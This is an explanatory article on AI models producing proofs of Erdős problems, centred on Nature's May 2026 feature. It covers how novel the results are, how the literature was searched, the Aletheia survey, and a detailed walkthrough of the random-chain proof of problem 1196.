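# AI models that propose new strategies for mathematical problems: the Nature report of May 2026 and what followed

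## What Nature reported in May 2026

Computers have helped to prove theorems for half a century, mostly by brute force. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map by reducing the problem to a large but finite number of cases and having a machine check them. Shurui Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, remarks that in such work the computer proposed no new ideas and only calculated faster than people can. Large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and write text in reply to a request, instead write out whole arguments in ordinary mathematical prose. During 2025 and 2026 some of those arguments settled questions that mathematicians had left open. It is often harder to judge whether such an argument contains a new idea than whether it is correct.

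On 21 May 2026, *Nature* published Davide Castelvecchi's feature *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (volume 653, pages 664–665). The journal's website carries the same text under the headline *‘It is incredible’*. Castelvecchi, a senior reporter at *Nature*, quotes mathematicians at universities and at two companies that build AI models. He reports that some of them had begun to see signs of originality in what the models wrote.

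### Proofs, models and Erdős problems

A conjecture is a general mathematical statement that someone believes is true but no one has yet proved. A proof is a chain of reasoning that covers every case at once. For example, checking pairs of odd numbers can't prove that two odd numbers always add up to an even number, because there are infinitely many pairs. But every odd number is one more than twice some whole number, so any two odd numbers can be written as 2a + 1 and 2b + 1, where a and b are whole numbers. Their sum is 2(a + b + 1), which is even. The strategy here is to rewrite odd numbers in that form, and the addition that follows is routine. Research proofs also combine a strategy with routine steps, and a mathematician who calls a proof original usually means its strategy.

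A counterexample is a single case that shows a general claim to be false. For example, the formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number, one divisible only by 1 and itself, for every whole number n from 0 to 39. Someone might conjecture from these cases that it always gives a prime. But n = 40 gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41, so the conjecture is false.

Liu defines an LLM as a device for guessing which token follows a given stretch of text. Tokens are units of text, usually whole words or pieces of words. More exactly, an LLM is a function that takes any finite sequence of tokens and returns a probability for each token that might come next. A program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and applies the function again, until the answer is complete. Training adjusts the numbers inside the function to improve its predictions. This design isn't specific to mathematics,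 and Castelvecchi points out that many of the recent advances came from systems built on general-purpose models (GPT from OpenAI, Gemini from Google, Claude from Anthropic) without special mathematical training.

Many recent models write out some working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Users often see only a summary of it. When OpenAI published a major proof in May 2026, for instance, it released an abridged version of the model's chain of thought. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, complains in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) that current AI tools are "quite opaque about their own problem-solving process", especially when their inner workings are a company secret. A reader of the finished proof can therefore see the strategy but may learn little about how the model came to it.

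Many of the test cases are questions that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed throughout his career. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester runs a website that catalogues more than 1,000 of these questions by number, and an "Erdős problem" is an entry in that catalogue. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) write in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the problems vary hugely in difficulty, in importance and in how much effort people had already spent on them. Some were famous, and Erdős offered money for a number of them. Others were forgotten until the website made them popular, which is one reason Bloom has objected to using the catalogue to measure progress in AI. A headline saying that AI has solved an Erdős problem may therefore refer to a landmark result or to a question that hardly anyone had tried to answer.

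Lean is a programming language in which a person or an AI model can write a proof so that a computer can check every step. A small core program, the kernel, accepts or rejects the proof, and a shared library called Mathlib supplies definitions and theorems that others have already entered. Translating an ordinary written proof into such a language is called formalization. According to Tao, the correctness of a formally verified proof no longer depends on its author's reputation or diligence. Lean does not check whether the idea behind the proof is new.

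### What Castelvecchi and his interviewees said

The feature opens with Liam Price, who had no formal training in mathematics and had not yet gone to university. In April 2026 Price used ChatGPT to solve Erdős problem 1196, a question from 1966 about sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. AI had already produced solutions to other Erdős problems, some of them for Price and his collaborator Kevin Barreto, a mathematics undergraduate at Cambridge. Unlike those solutions, this one used a strategy that surprised specialists. Jared Duker Lichtman, a mathematician at Stanford, compared it to a chess opening that people had not considered because of taste and convention.

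Castelvecchi writes that the systems are "still mostly rehashing techniques they absorbed from the existing literature", and he includes some of Price and Barreto's earlier solutions in that description. But in cases such as problem 1196, he writes, mathematicians had started to spot "glimpses of original 'thought'" in the surprising connections the models made between subfields. These cases are selected successes, and Castelvecchi gives no figure for how often the models fail. A month earlier, in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, Tao had warned of "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures".

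Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, said that a year earlier people had thought there might be "some fundamental obstruction" that would keep LLMs from ever going beyond their training data. In his view, no such obstruction had appeared. Castelvecchi writes that Bubeck and others now think it is only a matter of time before AI contributes on its own at the level of the greatest mathematicians, and then surpasses them.

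The 2030 date in the feature comes from Thang Luong, who heads the Superhuman Reasoning team at Google DeepMind. "I hope that perhaps by 2030," Luong said, "AI and mathematicians can jointly win a Fields Medal," the best-known prize in mathematics. This is a tentative hope about a partnership, so it would be wrong to cite him as predicting that an AI will win the medal by 2030. Luong and Bubeck both work for companies that sell the models, though that is no reason to dismiss their judgement.

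Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, who has no such stake, was lukewarm about the results so far. He called the solution of problem 1196 "reasonably interesting", said that earlier AI solutions to Erdős problems had not been even that, and criticized the hype. But he thought the sceptics were wrong about the future. He was puzzled that the models were not already making big discoveries, since their knowledge of existing mathematics is superhuman, their reasoning is strong and they never get tired or discouraged. Litt thinks it is unclear whether human mathematicians have some "secret sauce" that makes them uniquely creative, because nobody knows what makes a person good at mathematics.

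Litt, who says that the sceptics are mistaken about the future, once bet on their side. Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) quotes his account of a bet he made in March 2025 with Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize. Litt wagered, at three-to-one odds, that by 2030 AI tools would not be able to autonomously write papers as good as the best few of 2025 at a cost comparable to that of human experts. By February 2026 he expected to lose.

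Castelvecchi reports that models at the time could produce proofs of three or four pages at most. Luong said that models Google was testing internally already did better and might soon reach ten pages, but that a hundred was out of reach for the moment. According to Liu, an internal version of Claude produced a 108-page manuscript in August 2026 under a mathematician's direction.

Longer proofs would worsen an existing shortage of people to check them. Lauren Williams of Harvard explained that a model can write something that looks convincing, and that finding any mistake in it takes a lot of time. Mathematicians had begun to ask LLMs to check one another's proofs, or their own, but the models missed many errors and reported some that did not exist. Lean was safer but covered only a limited range of mathematics. The proof of problem 1196 was one of the few that software could formalize and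 certify automatically.

People still chose what to work on. Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, called that choice "more a judgement call" and expected humans to keep making it "for a while". Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University would not guess where things would stand in five years. The feature ends with Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon University, who said that the goal of mathematics is to understand mathematical phenomena and that people therefore have to stay involved. For Avigad, a machine that only certifies theorems as true would not meet that goal. This is a claim about the purpose of mathematics, so better models would not refute it.

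On 20 May, the day before the issue date, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture that Erdős made in 1946 about distances between points in the plane. Castelvecchi's feature does not mention this result, presumably because the printed pages had already closed, but the journal covered it separately in *AI cracks 80-year-old mathematics challenge* (2026). The feature's case for originality therefore relies on problem 1196, and its less favourable verdicts do not take the stronger OpenAI result into account. Litt was more positive about that result, and Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026) quotes him as calling it the first result an AI had produced autonomously that he found "exciting in itself".

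### Four degrees of novelty

"Original" and "rehashing" can each describe very different achievements. A four-step scale separates them by where a proof's strategy came from.

The lowest step is to find a published proof again, which solves the problem without a new idea. One of the AI proofs of January 2026 was for Erdős problem 397. Liu notes that this problem turned out to have been a question in China's selection test for the 2012 International Mathematical Olympiad. Such rediscoveries are easy to miss because the person who wrote the prompt may not know the old source.

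The next kind of result comes from applying a standard technique to an open problem, much as a plumber fixes an unfamiliar tap by changing the washer. Liu places the AI proof of Erdős problem 728 here because the problem was open but minor, and known methods were enough to solve it. Adamczewski and Bloom say much the same of many Erdős problems that AI had solved by late summer 2026.

A tool can also come from another subfield, when someone takes a method from one area of mathematics and makes it work on a problem elsewhere to which nobody had successfully applied it. Specialists tend to know the tools of their own area best, whereas a model has been trained on text from all areas, so one would expect results here given Litt's point about superhuman knowledge. OpenAI's account of its May result fits this description. The ideas in the proof were well known to algebraic number theorists, but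 it was surprising that they had consequences for a question in plane geometry. Castelvecchi's "surprising connections between subfields" also belong on this step.

Inventing a new concept ranks highest. Early maps showed hills as little pictures, which told a walker little more than that a hill was there. The contour line, which joins points of equal height, let people read the steepness of a slope from a map, and no skill in drawing hills would have produced it. Mathematicians call this kind of work theory building, and Tao considers it at least as important as problem solving. In November 2026 Liu still listed it among the open directions for AI. He wrote that current systems work largely within the "convex hull of known techniques", meaning roughly what one can reach by combining existing methods, but added that the notion is not well defined.

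The scale helps separate two readings of Bubeck's remark about training data. The fear may have been that LLMs could only repeat proofs they had read. Any correct proof for a problem with no solution in the literature refutes that, even if it uses a standard technique. Or the fear may have been that LLMs could only combine tools they had read about. Only a new concept would refute that, because even a surprising connection between two existing subfields combines known tools. Castelvecchi's reporting supports Bubeck on the first reading and leaves the second open.

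A proof's place on the scale is also separate from its importance. Google DeepMind (2026) proposed in February to classify AI-assisted mathematics by its significance and by the share of the work that the AI did. A forgotten problem may require a tool from another subfield. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that a small change to existing methods, which everybody had missed, may solve a famous one. They add that experts can need time to tell a significant new idea from repackaged old work.

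Even the lowest step can be hard to recognize. Volunteers keep a wiki of AI work on Erdős problems. One of its categories is for proofs that a model produced without significant human help but for which someone later found comparable literature. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counts about two dozen such entries in data up to 30 June 2026, and roughly 60 for which no one had found comparable literature. Some of those 60 may still move down the scale if someone finds an earlier paper with a comparable result.

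## Late 2025 to March 2026: first solutions, mostly from known techniques

The strongest argument for the suspicion Bubeck recalled, that LLMs could never go beyond their training data, is that training pushes a model towards text that resembles what people have already written. Nobody has yet written the proof of an open problem, so when the known arguments run out, the most likely next sentence is one that sounds like mathematics, whether or not it is true. On this view, a model should do well on textbook exercises but produce fluent nonsense on research problems.

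Training on existing text does not necessarily limit a model to that text, just as students who learn from existing proofs can go on to write new ones. Learning a method helps a model predict the next line of a proof, and the same method may work on a problem that isn't in any book. Developers also train many recent models to produce correct answers, not only to resemble human writing. But this shows only that new proofs were possible, and in the summer of 2025 there was little evidence that models could produce them.

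In July 2025 several AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. But as Quanta Magazine pointed out, those problems have known answers. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) suggests a cleaner experiment, training an LLM only on mathematics up to a certain date and comparing its discoveries with those of people. Without such a model, the nearest substitute was to test AI on unsolved problems, and Bloom's website had hundreds.

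### How Bloom's website became a testing ground

Bloom began collecting Erdős's questions in early 2023 because he found it hard to keep track of which ones people had solved. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, he put the first couple of hundred online mainly so he could reach the list from anywhere, and he used ChatGPT to write the code. He hoped modern methods would clear away the obscure problems and leave "a core of interesting, difficult problems". Between January 2024 and August 2025, 111 entries changed from open to solved, some because somebody found or confirmed an old proof.

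In August 2025 Bloom added a comment function, and people without university posts began to discuss the problems with professionals. One of them was Wouter van Doorn, who works for a customer-service company and had almost completed a master's degree in mathematics. That autumn he posted some progress on problem 1102, made without AI. Tao objected that the argument had a flaw, but van Doorn persuaded him that it did not.

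Most of the problems belong to number theory, combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging) and graph theory (the study of networks), where LLMs have done better than in other areas. One likely reason is that questions in these areas often need few definitions, so they fit into a short prompt. Because the problems vary so much in difficulty, even a fairly weak model may be able to solve one. The problems, which Erdős had scattered over more than 1,000 papers, were also all available in one place.

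The first AI successes on the list were literature searches. In October 2025 Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, thought problem 339 looked too easy to still be open. He asked ChatGPT, which pointed him to a published solution. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* reports that he and Sellke then used it to find old solutions to nine more problems. Their section of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) also lists partial progress on ten others and a misprint in the statement of another.

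OpenAI researchers said around this time that a GPT model had "found" the solution to an Erdős problem. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem* calls the claim technically true, since the model had found the solution in the literature. A reader could easily have thought the model had produced a new proof.

### Barreto and Price's attempts

Barreto and Price met in the summer of 2025 on a Discord server about AI. Castelvecchi writes that Price had no formal training in mathematics, while Quanta Magazine reports that he studied some at college but left before finishing. Late that year, they began giving Erdős problems to ChatGPT. According to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, they used the free version and chose problems at random until an AI researcher gave each of them a ChatGPT Pro subscription. They noticed that GPT-5.2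 made little progress if they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they worded their prompts to make problems seem easier than they were, which Barreto called "gaslighting".

Price also developed a routine for checking the answers. He asks the chatbot for a solution, pastes it into a fresh copy of the chatbot to be checked, and repeats the process until he has something that looks workable. The fresh copy has no record of how the first one reached its answer, so it can check only the written argument. But both copies have the same training and may miss the same errors. Price says he doesn't know enough mathematics to verify the final result, and Barreto helps him find mathematicians who can.

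Checks of this kind don't show whether a proof is new, which was the difficulty with problem 333. A set of whole numbers is sparse if its share of the numbers up to N shrinks towards zero as N grows, as happens with the squares. Erdős asked whether, for every sparse set A, there is a set B with far fewer than √N members up to N such that every member of A is the sum of two members of B. A set of m numbers has about m²/2 pairs, so it takes roughly √N numbers to produce every number up to N as a sum of two, and one might expect a sparse set to need fewer.

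Early on Christmas morning 2025, Barreto posted a solution. He wrote that, to the best of his and Price's knowledge, it was the first time an LLM had autonomously resolved an Erdős problem that no human had resolved. A few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had resolved the problem himself in a 1977 paper with Donald Newman, which predates the question. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), a team led by Google DeepMind, explain in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* that they could correct the claim quickly because their own AI system had already found the 1977 paper.

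Erdős and Newman had proved that some sparse sets need as large a B as dense ones do. For almost every set of n numbers up to N, a suitable B needs at least n/log N or √N/2 members, whichever is smaller, because there are too few small sets B to work for all the possible sets A. If n is N to the power 0.6, the set is sparse, but for large N it still needs a B with at least √N/2 members. Combining such sets at rapidly growing values of N gives a single infinite sparse set for which no suitable B exists, so the answer to problem 333 is no. Barreto admitted the mistake, said it was the second time he had made it, and asked everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully.

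### Problem 728

Ten days later he had another proof, for problem 728. The factorial n! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to n. The problem is to find how large the gap a + b − n can be when a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!. For instance, a = 5, b = 3 and n = 6 give a gap of 2, and 5! × 3! = 720 divides 6! × 2! = 1,440.

On 4 January 2026 Barreto announced a proof that started from an informal argument by GPT-5.2 Pro, which Harmonic's AI system Aristotle had turned into Lean. But the website's wording of the problem was vague, and other users concluded that the proof answered only one version of it. The next day Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument would also work for the version they had now agreed on, and on 6 January Aristotle produced a formal proof of that version too. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) describes this as the first Erdős problem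 that people regard as fully resolved by an AI system on its own. Tao said the AI had solved it "more or less autonomously".

Nat Sothanaphan, a software engineer, used ChatGPT to turn the Lean code into ordinary mathematics. The theorem is that the gap can be about as large as any chosen multiple of log n, for infinitely many n, even when a and b stay well below n. In the proof, n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k, so the gap is k. The condition then becomes that C(m + k, k) divides C(2m, m), where C(r, s) is the number of ways to choose s things from r. In the example above, m = 3 and k = 2, and C(5, 2) = 10 divides C(6, 3) = 20.

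One number divides another if no prime occurs more often in the first than in the second, so the proof can deal with each prime p separately. By a 19th-century theorem of Ernst Kummer, the number of times p divides C(2m, m) equals the number of carries when one adds m to itself in base p. For example, 3 is 11 in base 2, and 11 + 11 = 110 takes two carries, so 2 divides C(6, 3) = 20 exactly twice. The proof therefore needs an m whose doubling causes many carries in every relevant base. It must also avoid any m where an unusually high power of p divides one of the next k numbers, since that could make p occur too often in C(m + k, k).

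For primes above 2k there are always enough carries. For the smaller primes, m is picked at random between some large number M and 2M. In base p, for each such prime p, typically a third or more of m's digits will be large enough to force a carry, while unusually high powers of p are rare. If k is about the size of log M, there are so few of these primes that the probabilities of failure add up to less than one, so at least one m works for all primes.

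This strategy was already familiar. Erdős had studied a closely related divisibility question in 1968, and Carl Pomerance had used Kummer's theorem and the near-randomness of digits on similar questions in 2015. Pomerance kept k fixed, whereas the AI proof lets it grow with n and handles a more complicated divisor. When forum members asked Pomerance about the proof, he replied on 11 January that he could probably get a similar result by modifying his old argument, and he then wrote a note doing so. This history supports Liu's verdict that known methods were enough for problem 728. But a user called KoishiChan, who had often found older solutions to problems that AI had supposedly solved first, searched for an earlier solution to this problem and found none. If none exists, GPT-5.2 Pro did more than repeat a proof from its training data.

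Neel Somani used GPT-5.2 Pro to obtain a proof for Erdős problem 281, in number theory. Tao called it "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of AI solving an open problem, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*. Earlier proofs may have influenced the model, but Tao found its argument "rather different" from them.

### Google DeepMind's search through 700 problems

Successes like these don't show how often AI fails, because failures are less likely to be reported. Feng and 23 colleagues, including Barreto, instead recorded the outcomes for 700 problems that Bloom's website marked as open. They used Aletheia, an agent built on Google's Gemini Deep Think that writes a proof, checks it and revises it. Aletheia's own checking left 212 candidate solutions, which human experts then examined. The experts judged 63 to be correct but only 13 to be meaningful answers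 to the problem as intended, since a loosely worded problem can have a correct but uninteresting answer.

The team sorted the 13 by how original the AI's contribution was.

| Category | What Aletheia did | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous solution | Gave the first correct solution the team knows of | 652, 1051 |
| Partial solution | Did the same for part of the problem | 654, 1040 |
| Independent rediscovery | Worked out a solution that people later found in older work | 397, 659, 935, 1089 |
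| Literature identification | Pointed to an existing solution | 333, 591, 705, 992, 1105 |

That makes four apparently new results and nine old ones. The abstract still lists five new and eight old, but the team reclassified problem 935 as a rediscovery because experts already knew the argument, which was at the level of a graduate exercise.

Even the new results were mostly easy. Problem 654 is whether, among n points in the plane with no four on a circle, one must have almost n different distances to the others. Aletheia found a counterexample that takes a few lines. Half of the points lie on the horizontal axis at powers of 2, and half on the vertical axis at powers of 3, on both sides of the origin. From any point, the points on the other axis come in pairs at equal distance, so each point has at most about 3n/4 different distances to the others. A circle meets a line at most twice, so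 a circle through four of the points would have to contain two from each axis. By a school theorem about chords, a power of 2 would then equal a power of 3, which is impossible. Feng and colleagues write that the example is so simple that one wonders how carefully Erdős had thought the problem through.

Aletheia's solution to problem 652 follows immediately from a published theorem. The model cited a version of that theorem that the team could not find and that had the wrong exponents, but its reasoning still worked after the team corrected the exponents.

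Problem 1051 is the most substantial of the four. It concerns whole numbers a₁, a₂, a₃, … that grow extremely fast, and asks whether the infinite sum 1/(a₁a₂) + 1/(a₂a₃) + … must be irrational, meaning that it is not a fraction of whole numbers. If the sum were a fraction with denominator q, multiplying the part from the nth term onwards by q and by the first n numbers would cancel all the denominators and give a positive whole number, which is at least 1. But if each number is roughly the square of the one before, the product of the first n numbers is about aₙ² and that part of the sum is about 1/aₙ³, so the result is about q/aₙ, which eventually falls below 1. Most of the proof is spent showing that the numbers would have to grow this regularly if the sum were a fraction. Clearing denominators is a standard way to prove that a number is irrational, so here too Aletheia applied a known technique.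 Barreto formalized the proof in Lean, and he, four others and Aletheia generalized the result in a further paper.

Eiichi and Etsuko Bannai had solved problem 1089, one of the rediscoveries, in a remark in a 1981 paper, apparently without knowing that Erdős had asked the question. Aletheia's working never refers to that paper but repeatedly mentions its sequel. Feng and colleagues call this a very likely case of "subconscious" plagiarism, in which a model reproduces something from its training without citing it or showing any sign of having looked it up. They searched the logs of the other rediscoveries for direct copying, but could not rule out that a solution had reached the model through its training. Training an LLM only on mathematics up to a cut-off date would be one way to rule that out.

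### What "open" means on a list

Feng and colleagues conclude that these problems were open because of obscurity rather than difficulty. Sawhney and Sellke write that, in practice, the label "open" roughly means that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and did not find one. On 31 October 2025, 685 of the 1,105 problems then on the site had this label.

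Such a search can easily miss a solution. Whoever solved the problem may never have heard of Erdős's question, as the Bannais' paper shows, so their paper may not contain his name or wording. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told Scientific American that most Erdős problems stand alone and their solutions have no wider consequences. A solution to an obscure one is therefore rarely worth sending to a journal, and few people cite it.

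A claim that AI was the first to solve a problem is thus always provisional, since no search can prove that an older solution doesn't exist. A problem's age doesn't show that it is difficult either, since a question from 1975 may have received little attention. The website can also state a problem incorrectly. Its version of a stronger form of problem 75 lacked a condition, so Aletheia answered a slightly different question from the one intended.

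Success rates are equally hard to interpret. *From Solvers to Research* points out that 13 results out of 700 is not a success rate for proving theorems, because the 13 include solutions found in the literature and no one had established that all 700 problems were open. Counting only the four new results gives about 0.6%. The Decoder reports that a database of AI attempts by Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven shows success rates of one to two percent. By February 2026, AI tools had helped get about 100 Erdős problems marked as solved, mostly by finding old solutions. Litt said that month that "certain corners of the Internet" had vastly overhyped every individual result.

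### Why minor solutions still mattered

Litt also thought that AI was changing how mathematicians work, even by solving easy problems. If each attempt takes little time or money, a one percent success rate is enough to justify working through a long list of problems. Tao called this tedious and thankless work that people don't want to do. He expected mathematicians to move from studying one problem at a time to trying thousands at once and gathering statistics on the results.

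In 2025, Tao, Gómez-Serrano and two colleagues at Google DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. In this system, Gemini writes computer programs and improves them over many rounds. AlphaEvolve slightly improved the best known result on 23 of the problems and matched it on 36. Gómez-Serrano said an expert might have obtained any one of these results in a few months, but his team needed only a day or two for each, without being experts in many of the fields.

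Minor solutions also led to further work. Within a week of the proof for problem 728, AI had solved problems 729 and 401, and people then noticed that variations of the same argument solved both. Van Doorn takes ideas from LLMs and tries to simplify and generalize them. Ravi Vakil of Stanford, the president of the American Mathematical Society, worked with a version of Gemini on a problem in algebraic geometry. The model's proof of a simple case revealed a structure, and from it Vakil and his colleagues saw how to treat the general case.

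The most surprising result of these months came from outside the Erdős problems. In October 2025 five mathematicians used AlphaEvolve to search for large values of a quantity defined for pairs of permutations, which are the possible orders of a deck of cards. It returned a program of about 50 lines, which simplified to about five when the number of cards was a power of 2. The mathematicians analysed the short version and found that the permutations between the pair it produced formed a many-dimensional cube. One of them, Geordie Williamson, said that this structure had been "in front of our nose" for 50 years. No one had asked AlphaEvolve for cubes, and the mathematicians recognized them in its output, so it is hard to say how much of the discovery to credit to the AI. But the result can't have been a forgotten proof from the training data.

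The ease of producing solutions also had drawbacks. Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, stopped trying to solve them once AI could. Bloom complained about papers of 100 to 200 pages in which AI had written the proof, checked it and composed the text. He said no human had read them or was going to.

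## April 2026: the proof of Erdős problem 1196

Most of the problems that AI had solved by March 2026 were open because few people had tried them, but specialists had published partial results on problem 1196, which Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi posed in 1966. Scientific American reports that Lichtman, who had proved a closely related conjecture in a doctoral thesis, also tried this one and got stuck. On 13 April 2026 Price, who knew none of this history, gave the problem to GPT-5.4 Pro in a single prompt and received a proof.

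Three weeks later Price, Barreto, Lichtman, Tao, Boris Alexeev, Yanyang Li, Jibran Iqbal Shah and Quanyu Tang released a paper that explains the method and applies it to further problems. Their cleaned-up proof of problem 1196 needs little beyond calculus. Tao announced the paper in *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (2026), a post on the blog What's new.

### Primitive sets and the Erdős sum

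A set of whole numbers greater than 1 is primitive if no number in it divides another. The set {6, 10, 15} is primitive, but {6, 10, 30} is not, because 6 divides 30. The prime numbers form a primitive set, and so do the whole numbers from 101 to 200, since doubling any of them gives a number greater than 200.

Erdős measured such sets with a sum to which each member a contributes 1/(a log a), where log is the natural logarithm:

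f(A) = Σ 1/(a log a), added up over all a in A.

For {6, 10, 15} the contributions are about 0.093, 0.043 and 0.025, so f(A) is about 0.161. The hundred numbers from 101 to 200 add up to only about 0.14, because large numbers contribute so little. The sum over all whole numbers from 2 upwards grows without limit, though extremely slowly. But Erdős proved in 1935 that f(A) stays below one fixed bound for every primitive set A, including infinite ones.

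The sum for the set of all primes is about 1.637. Erdős conjectured that no primitive set has a larger sum, and Lichtman (2022) proved this in *A proof of the Erdős primitive set conjecture*. The conjecture is problem 164 on Bloom's list.

Problem 1196 is about primitive sets in which every number is large. The conjecture is that if all members of A are at least x, then

f(A) ≤ 1 + o(1),

where o(1) stands for a quantity that shrinks to zero as x grows. The sum may exceed 1 for a particular x, but the possible excess has to vanish in the long run.

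The 1 in the conjecture can't be replaced by anything smaller. This follows from the set of all numbers with exactly k prime factors, counting repeats. For k = 3 it begins 8, 12, 18, 20, 27. The set is primitive because a larger multiple of a number always has more prime factors. Its smallest member is 2ᵏ, so all its members are large when k is large, and Lichtman had already shown that f of the set approaches 1 as k grows. The primes above x don't work as an example, because their sum shrinks to zero as x grows. Lichtman also found that f of the set with k prime factors is lowest at k = 6. *Monotonicity of Erdős sums* (Padhi, 2026) has since proved that it rises at every step after that.

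### The older method and its lost factor

Dividing 60 by its largest prime factor, and then doing the same to each result, gives the sequence 60, 12, 4, 2, 1. Each number after the first divides the one before it, which makes the sequence a divisibility chain. A primitive set can contain at most one number from a divisibility chain, because for any two numbers in the chain, one divides the other.

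In 1935, Erdős in effect calculated the share of starting numbers whose chains pass through a given number a. The chain from n passes through a exactly when n = ab and b has no prime factor smaller than P(a), the largest prime factor of a, because the repeated division then removes all of b before it touches a. For a = 6, b must be odd, so one starting number in 12 has a chain through 6. The share is one in 30 for a = 10 and one in 45 for a = 15. No chain passes through two members of a primitive set, so the shares of all its members add up to at most 1.

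In general, the share for a is 1/a times the product of (1 − 1/p) over all primes p below P(a). Franz Mertens proved in the 19th century that this product is close to 1/(e^γ log P(a)), where γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577, and e^γ is about 1.781. The sum of 1/(a log P(a)) over a primitive set of large numbers is therefore at most about 1.781. Because P(a) is never larger than a, the Erdős sum f(A) has the same bound.

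Solving problem 1196 required lowering the limit from 1.781 to 1. Replacing log a by log P(a) weakens the bound a lot when a has only small prime factors, but hardly at all when P(a) is nearly as large as a. A set close to the limit would therefore have to consist of numbers of the second kind, and Lichtman showed that a primitive set can't contain too many of them. If every a in the set is less than P(a)^(1 + v), for some v between 0 and 1, the shares add up to at most about √v instead of 1. Combining the cases multiplies the limit by π/4, which lowers it to about 1.399, the best result before April 2026.

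That improvement came from looking at the second-largest prime factor as well as the largest. In a comment on Bloom's page *Erdős Problem #1196*, Lichtman describes a long-standing idea of extending this to the k largest prime factors, which led to a k-dimensional optimization problem that looked very complicated.

### Dividing at random

The AI's proof led to a different chain, in which each divisor is chosen at random. It is a Markov chain, a random process whose next step depends only on its current state. The probabilities come from the von Mangoldt function Λ, a standard tool in the study of prime numbers. Its value Λ(q) is log p if q is a power of a prime p, and 0 otherwise. For example, Λ(2), Λ(4) and Λ(8) all equal log 2, while Λ(6) = 0.

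The sum of Λ(q) over all divisors q of n is log n, because a prime p that occurs v times in n gives v divisors p, p², …, pᵛ, and each adds log p. The numbers Λ(q)/log n therefore add up to 1 and can serve as probabilities. At each step the chain moves from n to n/q with probability Λ(q)/log n, and it stops at 1.

From 12, for example, the chain can divide by 2, 4 or 3. The values of Λ are log 2, log 2 and log 3, and their sum is log 12, about 2.485. So the chain moves to 6 or to 3 with probability 0.279 each, and to 4 with probability 0.442. The older rule always moves from 12 to 4. The random rule also favours large prime factors, but it does not always divide by the largest one.

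### The proof

The aim is to build a random divisibility chain that starts at 1, moves through ever larger multiples, and visits each large number n with probability close to 1/(n log n). A primitive set contains at most one number from such a chain, so the probabilities of visiting the set's members add up to at most 1.

The construction uses the zeta function, ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, for s greater than 1. Its derivative ζ′ satisfies

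Σ Λ(q)/qˢ = −ζ′(s)/ζ(s),

where the sum runs over all q. This is the divisor identity for Λ in another form. Differentiating ζ term by term shows that −ζ′(s) is the sum of (log n)/nˢ. If one replaces log n by the sum of Λ(q) over the divisors of n and writes n = qm, this becomes the sum of Λ(q)/qˢ multiplied by the sum of 1/mˢ, which is ζ(s).

Now give every whole number a weight. Let ν(1) = 1, and for n greater than 1 let

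ν(n) = ∫ log n / (ζ(s) nˢ) ds, with s running from 1 to infinity.

These weights are invariant under the downward chain. If every number m carries an amount ν(m) and all of it takes one random step down, the amount that arrives at n is again ν(n). In symbols,

Σ ν(nq) × Λ(q)/log(nq) = ν(n), added up over all q greater than 1.

This follows from substituting the definition of ν(nq) into the left-hand side. The factor log(nq) cancels, leaving the integral of 1/(ζ(s) nˢ) times the sum of Λ(q)/qˢ. By the identity for ζ, that is the integral of −ζ′(s)/(ζ(s)² nˢ). Since −ζ′/ζ² is the derivative of 1/ζ, integration by parts turns this into ν(n). For n = 1, the integral is the total change in 1/ζ(s), which rises from 0 at s = 1 to 1 at infinity, so it equals ν(1).

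Invariance makes it possible to run the chain in reverse. Let the upward chain move from n to nq with probability

(ν(nq)/ν(n)) × Λ(q)/log(nq).

The invariance equation, divided by ν(n), says that these probabilities add up to 1.

Started from 1, the upward chain visits each n with probability exactly ν(n). This is true for n = 1. For a larger n, suppose that it is true for all smaller numbers. The chain can reach n only by a step from some n/q. The probability that it visits n/q and then steps to n is

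ν(n/q) × (ν(n)/ν(n/q)) × Λ(q)/log n = ν(n) × Λ(q)/log n.

Adding this up over the divisors q of n gives ν(n), because the numbers Λ(q)/log n add up to 1.

For a primitive set A, the sum of ν(a) over its members is then the probability that the chain ever meets A, so it is at most 1.

It remains to compare ν(n) with 1/(n log n). Close to s = 1, 1/ζ(s) is approximately (s − 1) − γ(s − 1)². Substituting s = 1 + t/log n in the integral gives

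ν(n) = (1/(n log n)) × (1 − 2γ/log n + O(1/log² n)),

where O(1/log² n) stands for an error of at most some constant times 1/log² n. If every member of A is at least x, then each term 1/(a log a) is larger than ν(a) by a factor of at most 1 + 2γ/log x + O(1/log² x). Therefore

f(A) ≤ 1 + 2γ/log x + O(1/log² x).

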